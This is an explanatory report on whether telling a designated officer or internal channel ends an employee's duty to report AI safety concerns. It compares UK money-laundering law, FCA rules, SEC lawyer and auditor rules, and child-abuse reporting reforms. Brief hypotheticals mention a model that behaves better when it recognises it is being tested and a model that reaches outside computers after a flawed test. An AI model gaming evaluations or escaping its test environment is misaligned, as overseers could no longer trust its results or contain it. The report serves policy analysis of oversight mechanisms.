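# Internal reporting channels and whether they discharge employee responsibility for AI safety concerns

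## What are internal reporting channels, and what would it mean for one to discharge a duty?

An internal reporting channel is any route an employer provides for staff to report concerns inside the organisation, such as a manager, a telephone hotline, a named officer or a board committee. Hospitals, banks and airlines have long had such channels. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now have them too, and ask employees to use them to report safety problems.

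To discharge a duty is to do what ends it. Someone who repays a loan, for example, discharges the debt and owes the lender nothing more. The question in this report is whether an employee likewise discharges a duty to report danger by telling the right person at work, even if that person does nothing.

The question is pressing at AI companies because they hold so much of the evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that most of what outsiders know about developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose. They cite a 2024 index on which the major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. Outsiders can test released models but usually can't test unreleased ones, and much of the present worry is about unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models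 are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that more than two dozen sources saw the gap between AI power and human control widening dangerously fast. They worry mostly about internal models, which usually have more capabilities than the public versions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of these insiders think the problem can be fixed and others want training to stop. In the same article, Anthropic replied that it may hold back releases even when that is costly, and OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Outsiders have little evidence for judging who is right, because the test results and transcripts belong to the companies. So it matters a good deal what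 happens when one of these employees makes a report.

### The channels and the path of a report

Most concerns go first to a manager. This is quick, and the manager knows the work, but the manager may have made the decision that worries the employee. A hotline avoids this problem. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the European Union's general whistleblower law, requires private employers with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel, which they can run themselves or hire an outside contractor to run. Employees may find it easier to call a contractor because it is outside the company, but that does not give the contractor any power over the company's models.

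A designated officer is the person an organisation names to receive reports and decide what to do with them. UK money-laundering law requires the businesses it covers to have one, called a nominated officer. In *ECSH33111*, a guidance page, the UK tax authority tells inspectors to check that this person is an employee senior enough to do the job effectively and independently. A board committee is the usual alternative when the concern is about the executives.

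Whatever the entrance, the path afterwards is much the same. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a set of voluntary guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization, divides it into receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. In more detail:

- **Intake.** The reporter may give her name openly, give it in confidence, or withhold it. Anonymity protects her best, but makes it harder for anyone to come back with questions. The EU directive leaves each member state to decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports at all.
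- **Triage.** Someone makes a first assessment, sorting the report by how likely and how severe the harm is, and assigns it to a person or team.
- **Investigation.** ISO's guidelines call for a systematic, independent and documented effort to establish the facts. The investigators may come from inside the organisation or outside it.
- **Decision.** The organisation fixes the problem, rejects the concern or passes it on. The directive's word for this whole stage is "follow-up", and it covers anything from an internal enquiry to closing the file.
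- **Feedback.** The organisation tells the reporter what it has done or intends to do, and why. Under the directive it must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of that.
- **External report.** Somebody, whether the officer or the original reporter, takes the matter to a regulator, the police or another public authority outside the organisation.

Under a European Union directive, member states must encourage people to report internally first where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. People may still go straight to the authorities if they prefer. The directive treats publication as a third category, so an employee who talks to a journalist has made neither an internal nor an external report.

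A concern can also stall after it is reported. In this report, a concern is stalled if the organisation has not resolved it, rejected it with reasons, or passed it on. A concern rejected with reasons is not stalled, even if the reporter thinks the reasons are bad, because she knows the organisation's answer and can decide what to do next. The directive's deadlines do not always prevent stalling, because the required feedback may describe action that the company merely envisages. A company can therefore meet the three-month deadline by saying that it plans to look into the matter, even if it has done nothing else about the concern.

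### Where a duty to report comes from

Before asking what ends a duty, it helps to know who imposed it. There are four main sources.

A *statute* can require a person to report and punish her if she does not. UK money-laundering law does this to people who work in banks and other regulated businesses. Many reporting laws impose no such duty on individuals. The EU directive requires employers to set up channels, but says only that workers "may" use them.

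*A regulator's conduct rules* bind members of a supervised profession or industry, on top of the general law. Even optional guidance can have force. LSAG, a group of bodies that supervise UK lawyers, says in its money-laundering guidance for barristers that they are not obliged to follow it, but that their regulators will consider whether they did and may ask them to justify a departure. A barrister could therefore have to answer to a regulator without having committed a crime. Most machine-learning researchers do not belong to a licensed profession, so this source of duty usually does not apply to them.

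*The employment contract or company policy* often gives an employee at an AI company the most specific instructions. Under OpenAI's safety framework, for example, any employee "can raise concerns" about violations through a company policy. This permits reporting but does not require it, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scored developers' frameworks, found that OpenAI's guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. Other employers require employees to report concerns, in which case an employee who keeps quiet breaks her contract.

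The remaining source of duty is *morality*. An employee who knows that people are in danger, and who could help them, may owe them something regardless of her contract. People disagree about how much she owes and for how long.

These sources of duty differ in who can release the employee from them. A company can release her from a duty she owes it, and can decide to require only one email to the compliance team. It can't waive her duties under a statute or her duties to strangers who might get hurt. So when a company tells staff that they have "done their part" by reporting, it may be right about company policy, but that doesn't settle whether they have met their other duties.

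This matters especially in AI because much dangerous conduct may break no law. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol. That clearly poses a risk and violates company policy, but it may not be illegal. If no statute requires an employee who sees this to act, she could be left with only the policy and her conscience to guide her.

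A case from outside AI shows how a report can satisfy a legal duty and leave a moral one open. A graduate assistant at Pennsylvania State University saw Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach, sexually abusing a boy in the locker-room showers. He went to the head coach, Joe Paterno, who told the university's athletic director. CBS News' *Did Joe Paterno Do Enough?* quotes the state's attorney general, Linda Kelly, who said the statute obliged Paterno to report to the school's administrators, "and he did that." The article also quotes Nick Cafardi, a law professor, who said that if you tell your superior and then find out that he never told the authorities, you have met your legal obligation but still have a "deeper moral ethical obligation."

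In *Official: Paterno didn't do enough to stop abuse* (Scolforo and Levy, 2011), state police commissioner Frank Noonan also distinguishes legal from moral duty. He says that Paterno may have fulfilled the legal requirement, but that anyone who knows of such abuse, from the university president to "the guy sweeping the building," has a moral responsibility.

Cafardi and Noonan agree about Paterno, but for slightly different reasons. In Cafardi's example, the further duty arises when the reporter finds out that his superior has failed to act. Noonan bases it on knowing about the abuse at all. Cafardi's version depends heavily on feedback, because a reporter who never hears what happened never learns that he has to act again. Under this version, a company could spare its employees any further duty just by telling them nothing, which seems like a reason to doubt that finding out can be the whole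 test. An employee who hears nothing for months surely has a reason to ask.

### Three protections that people confuse

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer sets up a safety test wrongly, and the model reaches computers outside the company. She notices the next morning and tells the designated officer. She might now have several questions, and different legal rules apply to them.

A discharge rule ends an employee's own duty to report once she has reported to the designated officer, even if the officer ignores the report. UK money-laundering law contains such a rule. Without one, whether she must tell anyone else depends on the terms of any duty she is under.

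The question *Will I be punished for my mistake?* is about immunity from penalties for one's own error. Bommasani and colleagues mention that US aviation incident reporting includes limited immunity from enforcement so that people will volunteer safety problems. The immunity is meant to get the mistake on record, and a pilot or engineer who has it may still have other reports to make.

An employee who fears being fired for speaking up needs retaliation protection, a legal ban on punishing employees for reporting. It works mostly after the fact. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, explains that an employee who has suffered retaliation can typically sue or file a complaint with a government agency, and may win money or her old job back. Retaliation protection gives her a right to report, but by itself it neither creates a duty to report nor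 ends one.

She could have any of these without the others. The law might forbid her employer to fire her but still hold her liable for failing to tell a regulator, or it might treat her duty as complete but let her employer fire her. When a company tells its staff "you are protected if you report", it is talking about being fired, but an employee could easily think it means that she has fulfilled her duty once she reports.

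Retaliation protection also has gaps. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports made inside the company as well as reports to the government, but only if they concern a violation of a law or regulation. LawAI imagines a company deploying a model after a test shows that, with a little coaxing, it gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a bioweapon. If deploying it breaks no law, the statute does not protect the tester who reports it. California's SB 53, a later law on the most capable AI models, has narrowed this gap.

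Some of the confusion comes from the term "safe harbour", which in this report means a rule that frees a person who reports in a set way from a liability or penalty. A discharge rule is one kind, since it frees the reporter from liability for not reporting further. Immunity for one's own error is another. A third is a US trade-secrets law that since 2016 has shielded people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Retaliation protection is not a safe harbour in this sense, because it restrains the employer without changing the employee's own liabilities. Other writers use the phrase differently. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, call for a "safe harbor" that would give legal cover to outside researchers who test AI models, rather than to employees.

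### What a designated officer adds, and what can go wrong

There is a good case for sending reports to one officer. Evidence of danger often arrives in pieces. One researcher notices that a model behaves better when it seems to know it is being tested, while a security engineer sees network traffic she can't explain. Neither observation is alarming alone, and neither person knows of the other's, but an officer who receives both can put them together. UK money-laundering law requires the nominated officer to do this by considering each report in light of the other relevant information available to the firm. A good officer also brings expertise that the reporter may lack, and can keep the details confidential. Confidentiality matters more in AI than in most fields because a public description of a dangerous capability could help someone reproduce it.

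But the outcome now depends on one person's judgement. The officer may be overworked, wrong, or reluctant to tell the chief executive that a launch should wait. More reports don't necessarily help, because the same officer judges them all. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer wrongly sets aside one serious concern in five. If ten employees report the same problem only to that officer, the chance that it goes no further can still be one in five. If one of them also tells a regulator who errs just as often, and independently, the chance falls to one in twenty-five.

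Under a discharge rule, the employee need not take that second route, and she will often be glad not to if she has a mortgage and a demanding job. The rule does not usually forbid her to take it, and some people still will. We also shouldn't rely too heavily on the one-in-twenty-five figure, since a regulator who has to depend on the company's own account of its model is not really making an independent judgement.

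## When does telling a designated officer legally end the duty to report?

UK money-laundering law has the clearest discharge rule, because Parliament spelled out what an employee must tell the nominated officer and what the officer must then do. Money laundering is handling the proceeds of crime, usually to make them look legitimate. A law firm can commit one of the main offences just by letting criminal money pass through its client account, according to *Proceeds of crime*, guidance from the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales.

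A bank clerk, for example, may have a customer who owns a small café and whose account normally takes in a few thousand pounds a month. One day £60,000 arrives from a company she has never heard of, and he asks her to send it abroad that afternoon. When she asks what the money is for, he is vague, then irritated, and she begins to suspect that it comes from a crime.

### When the clerk has to report

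Under *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 330* (2002), she commits an offence if all of these are true:

1. She knows or suspects that another person is engaged in money laundering, or has reasonable grounds to know or suspect it.
2. The information came to her in the course of business in the regulated sector, which includes banking.
3. She can identify the launderer or the whereabouts of the money, or she believes (or ought to believe) that her information may help someone else to.
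4. She does not pass the information to a nominated officer or to the National Crime Agency (NCA), the law-enforcement body that receives these reports, as soon as is practicable.

The threshold for suspicion is low. The SRA quotes a 2006 appeal judgment, *R v Da Silva*, which required a possibility that is "more than fanciful" and held that "a vague feeling of unease" is not enough. An odd payment isn't automatically suspicious. JMLSG's *Prevention of money laundering/combating terrorist financing* (2020), guidance from a group of financial trade associations, treats it as a reason to ask more questions, since many honest customers have erratic accounts. The clerk did ask, and the answer made the payment look more suspicious. She doesn't have to work out which crime produced the money.

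An employee could also be guilty without suspecting anything, if she had reasonable grounds for suspicion. This stops her from escaping the duty by refusing to think about what she sees. The rule is also a little frightening because, as JMLSG warns, a jury may decide with hindsight what she should have noticed. Parliament softened it with a defence for people whose employers never gave them the specified training, but the defence only helps those who didn't know or suspect.

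The rule that the duty covers only information from work is easier to apply. If she hears at a party that the café owner deals drugs, section 330 doesn't require her to report it, although she may. She also doesn't have to report information that nobody could use. JMLSG gives the example of a stolen chequebook, where the bank may not know who the thief is or where the money went, and may have no information that would help anyone find out.

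### How the report ends her duty

To convict the clerk under section 330, a prosecutor must prove that she told neither the nominated officer nor the NCA. Properly telling one of them therefore ends her duty, though no sentence in the section expressly releases her. She can also skip the officer and go straight to the agency, which would be sensible if she thought the officer was involved in the money laundering.

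JMLSG also concludes that an employee who has reported appropriately to the nominated officer, or to the officer's delegate, "has fully satisfied his statutory obligation". This is industry guidance, but judges must consider whether a defendant followed relevant guidance that the Treasury had approved. The quotation is from the 2020 edition. JMLSG amended the same chapter in February 2026, but Regulation Tomorrow's *JMLSG publishes revisions* (2026) lists changes only to the chapter's paragraphs on data protection.

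For the report to count, her employer must have nominated the recipient for this purpose, and she must make the report in the course of her employment. She must say who the customer is and where the money is, as far as she knows, and give the information that made her suspicious, so just asking the recipient to watch the café account wouldn't be enough.

Telling her line manager wouldn't be enough either. JMLSG accepts that a bank may let staff talk to a manager first, but the clerk must still decide for herself whether to report, and the bank shouldn't use the conversation to keep her suspicion from the officer. The manager now knows about the payment and has to consider whether he must report it. The responsibility doesn't pass to him alone, as it would in many workplaces, but rests with both of them until a report reaches the officer.

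### What the officer must do with it

The clerk's duty ends when she sends her report, but *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 331* (2002) then places a duty on the nominated officer by creating a separate offence. He commits it if her report gives him knowledge, suspicion or reasonable grounds for suspicion, it contains something that could help to find the launderer or the money, and he doesn't tell the NCA as soon as is practicable. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, the same as for the clerk's offence. Like her, he can plead a reasonable excuse, but he can't use her defence of having had no training.

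The designated officer doesn't have to forward everything. If he looks into the payment and finds good evidence that the café owner has just sold his late mother's flat, he can close the matter. But he can still be guilty if he was honestly unconvinced and missed reasonable grounds for suspicion. JMLSG also tells firms to record why they did or didn't make a report, which lets an investigator check the decision later.

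An officer under this duty needs enough independence to carry it out. Firms regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must appoint a money laundering reporting officer to oversee their compliance with its rules, and *ECSH33111* notes that the same person may also be the nominated officer. According to JMLSG (2026), the FCA must approve each officer before he takes up the role. He must be free to contact the FCA on his own authority, and also the National Crime Agency if he is the nominated officer, so he shouldn't need the chief executive's permission to make a report. Senior management must also give him enough staff and technology.

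If he puts her report in a drawer anyway, he may have committed a crime, but she hasn't.

### What the report does not cover

The café owner is still waiting for his transfer. The clerk has met her duty to report, but sending money she suspects is criminal could be a separate laundering offence. To protect herself, she needs consent to send it.

Under *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 335* (2002), the nominated officer can give that consent to an employee who has reported to him. But *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, Section 336* (2002) forbids him to give it until he has reported to the NCA himself and one of these things has happened:

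- the agency has consented;
- seven working days have passed and the agency hasn't refused;
- the agency has refused within those seven days, and a 31-day waiting period, called the moratorium, has run out.

An officer who consents too early, knowing or suspecting that the payment is a prohibited act, also faces up to five years in prison.

Suppose he reports to the agency on Monday 2 November 2026. The seven working days begin on Tuesday and end on Wednesday 11 November. If he has heard nothing by the end of that day, he may give consent and the clerk may send the money on Thursday. If the agency refuses on the 11th, that day counts as the first of the 31, so the moratorium ends on Friday 11 December. A court can extend it. *Courts can side step consent regime under POCA but not often*, by the law firm Allen & Overy, gives the maximum under a 2017 Act as 186 days.

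The agency's silence therefore counts as consent, but the officer's does not. The seven days start only after he reports to the agency, not when the clerk reports to him, and his only deadline is "as soon as is practicable". If he never reports, the payment stays frozen and the café owner keeps phoning the branch. This gives the bank a commercial reason to deal with the clerk's report, as well as a legal one. An engineer's report about a dangerous AI model would have the same effect only if it held up something the company wanted to do, such as releasing the model.

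The clerk has done what section 330 requires once she tells the officer, even if she still suspects the payment after he decides it is innocent, makes no report to the agency and tells her to go ahead. Whether she can safely send the money is less clear, because on the wording of section 336 the officer has no power to consent to a prohibited act without going to the agency first. The difficulty goes away if he explains his reasons and they remove her suspicion. If he only tells her the payment is fine, she may be exposed to liability if the money later turns out to be criminal.

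Even proper consent covers only the transaction described in the report, and the SRA warns that an identical payment next month would need a fresh request. Consent doesn't make the money legitimate or stop the police from investigating the customer.

#### What she can say to the customer

The clerk can't explain the delay by telling the café owner that she has reported him. That would be an offence, called tipping off, if it were likely to prejudice an investigation. JMLSG notes that it can also be an offence to reveal that an investigation is under way or being considered. So she has to put him off, possibly for weeks, without giving the real reason.

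#### What happens when she learns more

Her report covers what she knew when she made it. If another £40,000 arrives on Thursday, she has to report that as well. JMLSG advises staff to report each further transaction by the same customer, whether or not it resembles the original one, until the officer tells them he won't report to the NCA. Even after that, new information could give her new grounds for suspicion, and section 330 would apply again.

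If the officer says nothing, she keeps working and keeps telling him about new payments, but she never acquires a legal duty to go over his head about the old one. Like Cafardi in the Sandusky case, she might think she morally owes something more, but section 330 doesn't require it.

#### Asking for advice

A solicitor can ask the nominated officer whether something is worth reporting without yet reporting it. Under section 330, a lawyer, accountant, auditor or tax adviser who seeks the officer's advice about making a disclosure, without intending to make one, has not made a disclosure. Any duty to report therefore remains. The Law Society's *Legal professional privilege* explains that the consultation can also keep the information legally privileged, in which case the officer has no duty to pass it on. It suggests that firms use a special form for actual disclosures, so that they can treat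 anything said beforehand as a request for advice.

This exception doesn't extend to bank clerks. If a clerk gives the officer the name, the account and the reason for her suspicion at work, she appears to have made a valid disclosure, even if she only wanted his opinion. If she asks about a hypothetical payment by an unnamed customer, she hasn't made one, because she has left out information the officer needs. A written report prevents later arguments about what she meant. Written reports would also be useful at an AI company, where a researcher may believe she reported a concern to a safety lead who remembers only a casual conversation.

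#### Duties under other laws

A suspicion report covers only suspected money laundering. The SRA reminds solicitors that sending one to the NCA does not remove their duties to report sanctions breaches to the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation or another solicitor's misconduct to the SRA.

### How often prosecutors use these offences

Prosecutors rarely use these offences. Justice Ministry figures for 2012 to 2021 show 21 criminal cases against employees for failing to report under section 330, and two against nominated officers under section 331. Courts convicted 16 employees and four officers over the same period. The officers' convictions outnumber the new cases against them, presumably because some of the prosecutions had started earlier. For comparison, the NCA received about 901,000 suspicion reports in the year to March 2022.

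The figure of 23 could mean that nearly everyone complies, or that prosecutors seldom look for people who don't. Ruth Paley, the lawyer who obtained the figures, thought the defendants were probably involved in wider crime, such as staff placed in a branch to help launderers, rather than people who had done their jobs badly. If she is right, honest clerks were never very likely to be prosecuted, and the discharge rule mostly gives them certainty about their legal position. The threat of prosecution still seems to influence behaviour, since the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, found in 2019 that it encouraged officers to file poor-quality reports to protect themselves.

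The small number of cases against officers is more worrying, because the clerk relies on the officer's fear of prosecution. Prosecutors did pursue Dominic Thorncroft, who owned and ran a London money-transfer business and was also its reporting officer. Fraudsters moved £850,000 through the business. In 2021 a jury acquitted him of laundering the money, but he was convicted of failing to report suspicious payments. An officer can therefore be convicted of failing to report even when prosecutors can't prove that he laundered money.

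Between 2012 and 2016 a jewellery wholesaler called Fowler Oldfield moved nearly £290 million of suspicious cash into and through NatWest. The FCA found that staff flagged its large cash deposits internally at least 11 times in that period. NatWest filed no report about the company until July 2014, when it learned from the NCA that the company was already under investigation. The threat of prosecution under section 331 had not been enough to get a report to the NCA before then. A court fined the bank £265 million in December 2021 for breaching money-laundering rules, but by September 2023 no employee had been prosecuted over the reporting failures. Any member of staff who had properly told the nominated officer had done all that section 330 required.

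### The FCA's guidance for other concerns

Now suppose the clerk discovers that her branch is misleading customers about the charges on an investment. This isn't money laundering, so the Proceeds of Crime Act doesn't help her. But as a member of staff at a bank, she is bound by rule 3 of the FCA's individual conduct rules, which requires her to be open and cooperative with regulators, and she might reasonably wonder whether she has to phone them.

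The FCA's *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules* advises that there is "no duty on a person to report information directly" to the regulator unless that person is one of those at the firm responsible for doing so. If the FCA asks an employee questions, she can breach the conduct rule by failing to report the answers promptly through the firm's internal procedures. If the firm has no such procedures, she has to answer the FCA directly.

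This is close to a discharge rule, but the FCA hasn't promised that an internal report satisfies all the clerk's duties. It has told ordinary staff only that rule 3 doesn't require them to volunteer information to the regulator themselves. They can still breach the rule on skill and care by failing to give their own firm material information that they ought to know it needs, so the clerk should still report the charges inside the bank. The FCA also lists as a breach of the rule on integrity knowing that the regulator has misunderstood a material issue and failing, without reasonable cause, to tell it. If the clerk tells the compliance team about the charges and then watches the bank give the FCA a false account of them, she might argue that her internal report was a reasonable cause for saying nothing more, but the guidance doesn't settle the point.

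She can also take on a duty that she didn't have. She can leave the decision to the compliance team, but if she tries to sway it against telling the regulator, or tries to obstruct a report, the FCA will treat her as one of the people responsible for deciding whether to report.

The clerk usually needs only to follow the internal procedure, but senior managers must disclose information that the FCA would reasonably expect to know, even if it hasn't asked. When something falls outside their own area, they may assume that the responsible colleague is dealing with it unless they have reason to think otherwise. If they aren't sure, the FCA expects them to make enquiries rather than disregard the matter. They must also take reasonable steps to see that staff in their part of the business pass on matters that the firm has to notify to the FCA.

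### What the handover depends on

The clerk can leave her suspicion with the nominated officer because he now has a legal duty of his own. Without section 331, her report would end her duty without creating one for anyone else, and the café owner might escape investigation if the officer didn't read it. The NatWest case shows that a legal duty may not be enough in practice, but the duty at least gives investigators an identifiable person to question and a law to apply to what he did.

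The handover also requires a definition of what must be reported. Parliament defined money laundering and the courts have explained suspicion, so the clerk, the officer and a jury years later all consider the same question, even if they answer it differently. A researcher at an AI company might think that a model did well on a safety test only because it recognised the test. She may be right, and the problem may matter far more than £60,000. But unless someone has defined what she must report, it is hard to tell when she has reported it, and harder still to show that the officer was wrong to dismiss it.

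Finally, the officer must have someone outside the company to report to. Section 331 requires the officer to tell the NCA, not just the board, and the NCA doesn't share the bank's interest in keeping a customer. The agency can refuse consent to the payment. It may also have information that the bank lacks, as it did with Fowler Oldfield, and can notice when a bank fails to report a customer it should have reported.

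An AI company could easily copy the clerk's side of this arrangement by writing into its policy that a report to the safety officer completes an employee's duty. It could also discipline an officer who failed to act on reports and promise to tell a regulator about the serious ones. But it can't make the officer's failure a crime or give an outside agency the legal power to delay a launch, so the employee would be relying on the company to keep its promises.

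## When does the duty continue after an internal report?

The bank clerk can stop once she has told the nominated officer, but lawyers for American public companies, the firms that audit those companies, and people who work with children often can't. They may have to check what became of their report, take it to someone more senior, or tell the authorities themselves.

### A lawyer who has to judge the answer

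After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write a reporting rule for lawyers. The rule, Part 205 of the SEC's regulations (Securities and Exchange Commission, 2012), applies to lawyers who represent a public company before the SEC, including those who advise on documents the company will file with it.

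Suppose an in-house lawyer who works directly under the chief legal officer is checking a draft annual report that counts $40 million from a contract. She finds an email in which the customer cancelled that contract before the end of the year.

She has to act if she has credible evidence on which "it would be unreasonable" for a prudent and competent lawyer "not to conclude" that a material violation is reasonably likely. The double negative leaves some room for lawyers to disagree. It also seems to set a higher bar than the clerk's, since a suspicion can fall well short of a likelihood. If the email meets the test, she goes through these steps:

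1. She reports the evidence at once to the chief legal officer, or to him and the chief executive together.
2. He makes whatever inquiry he reasonably thinks appropriate. If he decides there was no violation, he must tell her so and explain why. Otherwise he must take all reasonable steps to get an appropriate response from the company, and tell her about it.
3. She decides whether the company has responded appropriately and within a reasonable time. If she reasonably believes it has, she "need do nothing more" under the rule about her report.
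4. If not, she takes the evidence to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts. In a company without one, she goes to another committee made up entirely of directors whom the company doesn't employ, or failing that to the whole board.
5. If she still isn't satisfied, she must explain why to the officers and directors she told.

She can go straight to the directors if she reasonably believes it would be futile to tell the two executives.

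The clerk has nothing like step 3. Her duty is over even if her officer never responds, whereas the lawyer's duty continues if the chief legal officer doesn't respond. If six weeks later he has told the lawyer only that the finance team is looking into it, and the company is about to publish the report, she probably has to go to the audit committee. The rule doesn't give a number of days, so she has to judge for herself when a reasonable time has passed.

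The company's response is appropriate if it gives her reasonable grounds to believe that there was no violation, or that the company has fixed the problem and made a repeat less likely. It can also be appropriate if the company, with the directors' consent, has had a lawyer review the evidence and has either substantially followed his recommendations or been told by him that he could properly assert a "colorable defense", which is roughly an arguable one. So an arguable defense may be enough to satisfy her, even if the company hasn't corrected the problem.

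The mandatory steps are also all internal. She may give the SEC confidential information in some cases, such as when she reasonably believes this is necessary to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, but she doesn't have to. If the whole board ignores her, she can explain to the directors why they are wrong, and Part 205 requires nothing more of her.

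If a more junior lawyer works under a supervising lawyer other than the chief legal officer, she complies by telling the supervisor, who then has to follow the steps. She may go further if she reasonably believes the supervisor has failed to follow them, but she doesn't have to. Part 205 therefore lets her hand the duty to another lawyer who owes the same professional duties.

### The committee that ends the lawyer's duty

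If her company has a qualified legal compliance committee, the lawyer can also discharge her duty to report by taking the matter to that committee. She then "is not required to assess" the company's response. The rule sets conditions on who sits on the committee and what they can do.

The committee must have at least three members, all directors. At least one must come from the audit committee, and at least two others must not be employed by the company, directly or indirectly. Audit committee members at listed companies must also be independent. Under the U.S. Code, they generally can't take consulting or advisory fees from the company on top of their pay as directors.

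The board must give the committee authority to hire experts, decide whether to investigate and recommend a response by majority vote. If the company then fails in any material respect to carry out that response, the committee can notify the SEC. The committee must also have written procedures for handling reports confidentially. The company must have formed it before the lawyer reports, which makes it harder for the company to pick three sympathetic directors after learning of the problem.

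An audit committee can also serve as the compliance committee if it meets these conditions. The lawyer might therefore take the same email to equally independent directors at two companies and have to follow up at only one, because the directors at the other have procedures for her report and explicit authority to take the matter to the regulator.

They might not use that authority, because they are still directors of the company and an accounting scandal would embarrass them too. Part 205 also gives them no deadline for going to the SEC, while a nominated officer who fails to pass on a report risks prison. Fisch and Gentile, in *The Qualified Legal Compliance Committee*, doubted that such committees would be effective without further incentives.

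### An auditor who has to tell the regulator

Now suppose the company's outside auditors find the cancelled contract. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, can eventually require them to tell the SEC. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Adopts New Audit Requirements* (1997), one aim was to expose fraud before it caused losses and lawsuits.

The U.S. Code requires auditors to report signs of an illegal act inside the company first. The audit firm must work out whether the act is likely to have happened and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. It must then inform management as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

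Most problems can end there, because the firm has to go to the full board only if it concludes all of the following:

- the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts;
- senior management hasn't taken timely and appropriate action, and the board hasn't made it do so;
- this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the firm's resignation.

If the board receives the auditors' report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC and send the auditors a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives by then, the auditors have until the end of Wednesday to give the SEC their own report.

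The firm can resign instead, but it must still send the report by Wednesday. This requirement seems right because the regulator learns nothing from a quiet resignation, even though resigning in protest may feel like the end of one's responsibility.

Congress also barred private lawsuits against the firm over what it says in its report to the SEC, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one. These duties belong to the firm, so a junior accountant who spots the email has no duty under Section 10A to contact the SEC herself.

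The one-day deadlines are less strict than they look, because they start only when the firm has reached its conclusions and reported to the board. Until then it has to act "as soon as practicable", just like the nominated officer. The audit committee also hires the auditors and sets their fees, which gives the auditors some reason to hope that management will fix things. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* (2025) describes reports under the rule as rare. Boards may usually act before the deadlines start, or auditors may avoid reaching the conclusions that would start them, but we can't tell which from the number of reports.

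### Why Pennsylvania stopped relying on the person in charge

Pennsylvania used to have a rule for reporting child abuse that resembled the clerk's. A member of staff at a school or other institution had to notify the person in charge immediately. That person would then "assume the responsibility and have the legal obligation to report", in the wording that RAINN's *Pennsylvania Mandatory Reporting Requirements Regarding Children* (2024) reproduces. The law therefore appeared to transfer the duty from the employee to the person in charge.

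Internal reporting failed badly in the Sandusky case. Mike McQueary, a graduate assistant, reported to Paterno, who told the athletic director, but the university's leaders did not tell the police or the child-protection authorities.

The state legislature set up a task force in response to the scandal, according to WESA's *Child Protection Task Force Members Appointed*. Its chairman, district attorney David Heckler, argued in the Joint State Government Commission's *Child Protection in Pennsylvania* (2012) that staff should report directly to the police or to ChildLine, the state's child-abuse hotline, rather than to administrators "who may be motivated to hush things up". The task force also wanted the law to make clear that colleges had the same reporting duties as secondary schools, which suggests that some people had doubted this.

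The legislature changed the rule effective 31 December 2014. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Provisions and Responsibilities for Reporting Suspected Child Abuse*, staff now report to the state first and notify the person in charge immediately afterwards. The words "assume the responsibility" no longer appear. Because the state already has the report, the person in charge can't prevent it, and now has to help the institution cooperate with the investigation.

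Today McQueary would have to report the abuse himself, and Paterno couldn't meet his own duty just by telling the athletic director. It is harder to say whether a direct report would have stopped Sandusky, because a report to the authorities helps only if they handle it competently. Heckler firmly believed that the crimes would have come to light ten or twelve years earlier with a specialist investigative team and a child advocacy centre in the county.

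#### Duplicate reports and busy agencies

If every teacher who hears about an incident has to report it, the hotline may get thirty calls about one child. Pennsylvania deals with this by requiring no more than one report from an institution. This saves time, but a second teacher may have seen something the first one missed. Heckler's task force wanted the state to keep even unfounded reports in a secure file so investigators could connect them later.

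Capacity is a more difficult problem. Investigators who spend time on weak reports have less time for serious ones, and an internal officer could have filtered out some of the weak ones. Heckler warned that legal mandates are meaningless if nobody can carry them out, and he expected the new reporting technology to cost millions of dollars. These are good reasons to fund the agency properly, but weaker reasons to send reports back to administrators, who might filter out the ones that embarrass them.

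### England's halfway rule

England will soon try an intermediate approach. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) will require adults who work or volunteer with children in certain roles to notify the police or the local council when they have reason to suspect a child sex offence. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to NSPCC Learning's *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026), but the duty hasn't started yet. In *Offences against Children*, the Home Office minister Jones (2026) expected the duty to begin no earlier than twelve months after that date.

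Schools and sports clubs often have a designated safeguarding lead, who handles concerns about children. A government factsheet with the same title as the Act it describes, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that a newly qualified professional can refer an incident to the lead, who then notifies the authorities. The Act itself is stricter than this simple handover suggests.

Suppose a child tells a swimming coach on Monday that another adult has abused him. The coach tells the safeguarding lead, who promises to call the council the next day. She doesn't have to notify anyone herself for up to seven days, as long as she reasonably believes that he will do it within that time. Three things could happen next:

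- He tells her that he has called, and she reasonably believes him. Her duty is over.
- He tells her on Wednesday that he has decided not to call. She can no longer believe that he will, so she must notify the police or the council herself as soon as practicable.
- She hears nothing. After seven days she can't rely on his promise any longer and must make the notification.

She only needs to know whether somebody has notified the council, and doesn't have to judge how well it handles the case. This makes her question much easier than the one the company lawyer faces.

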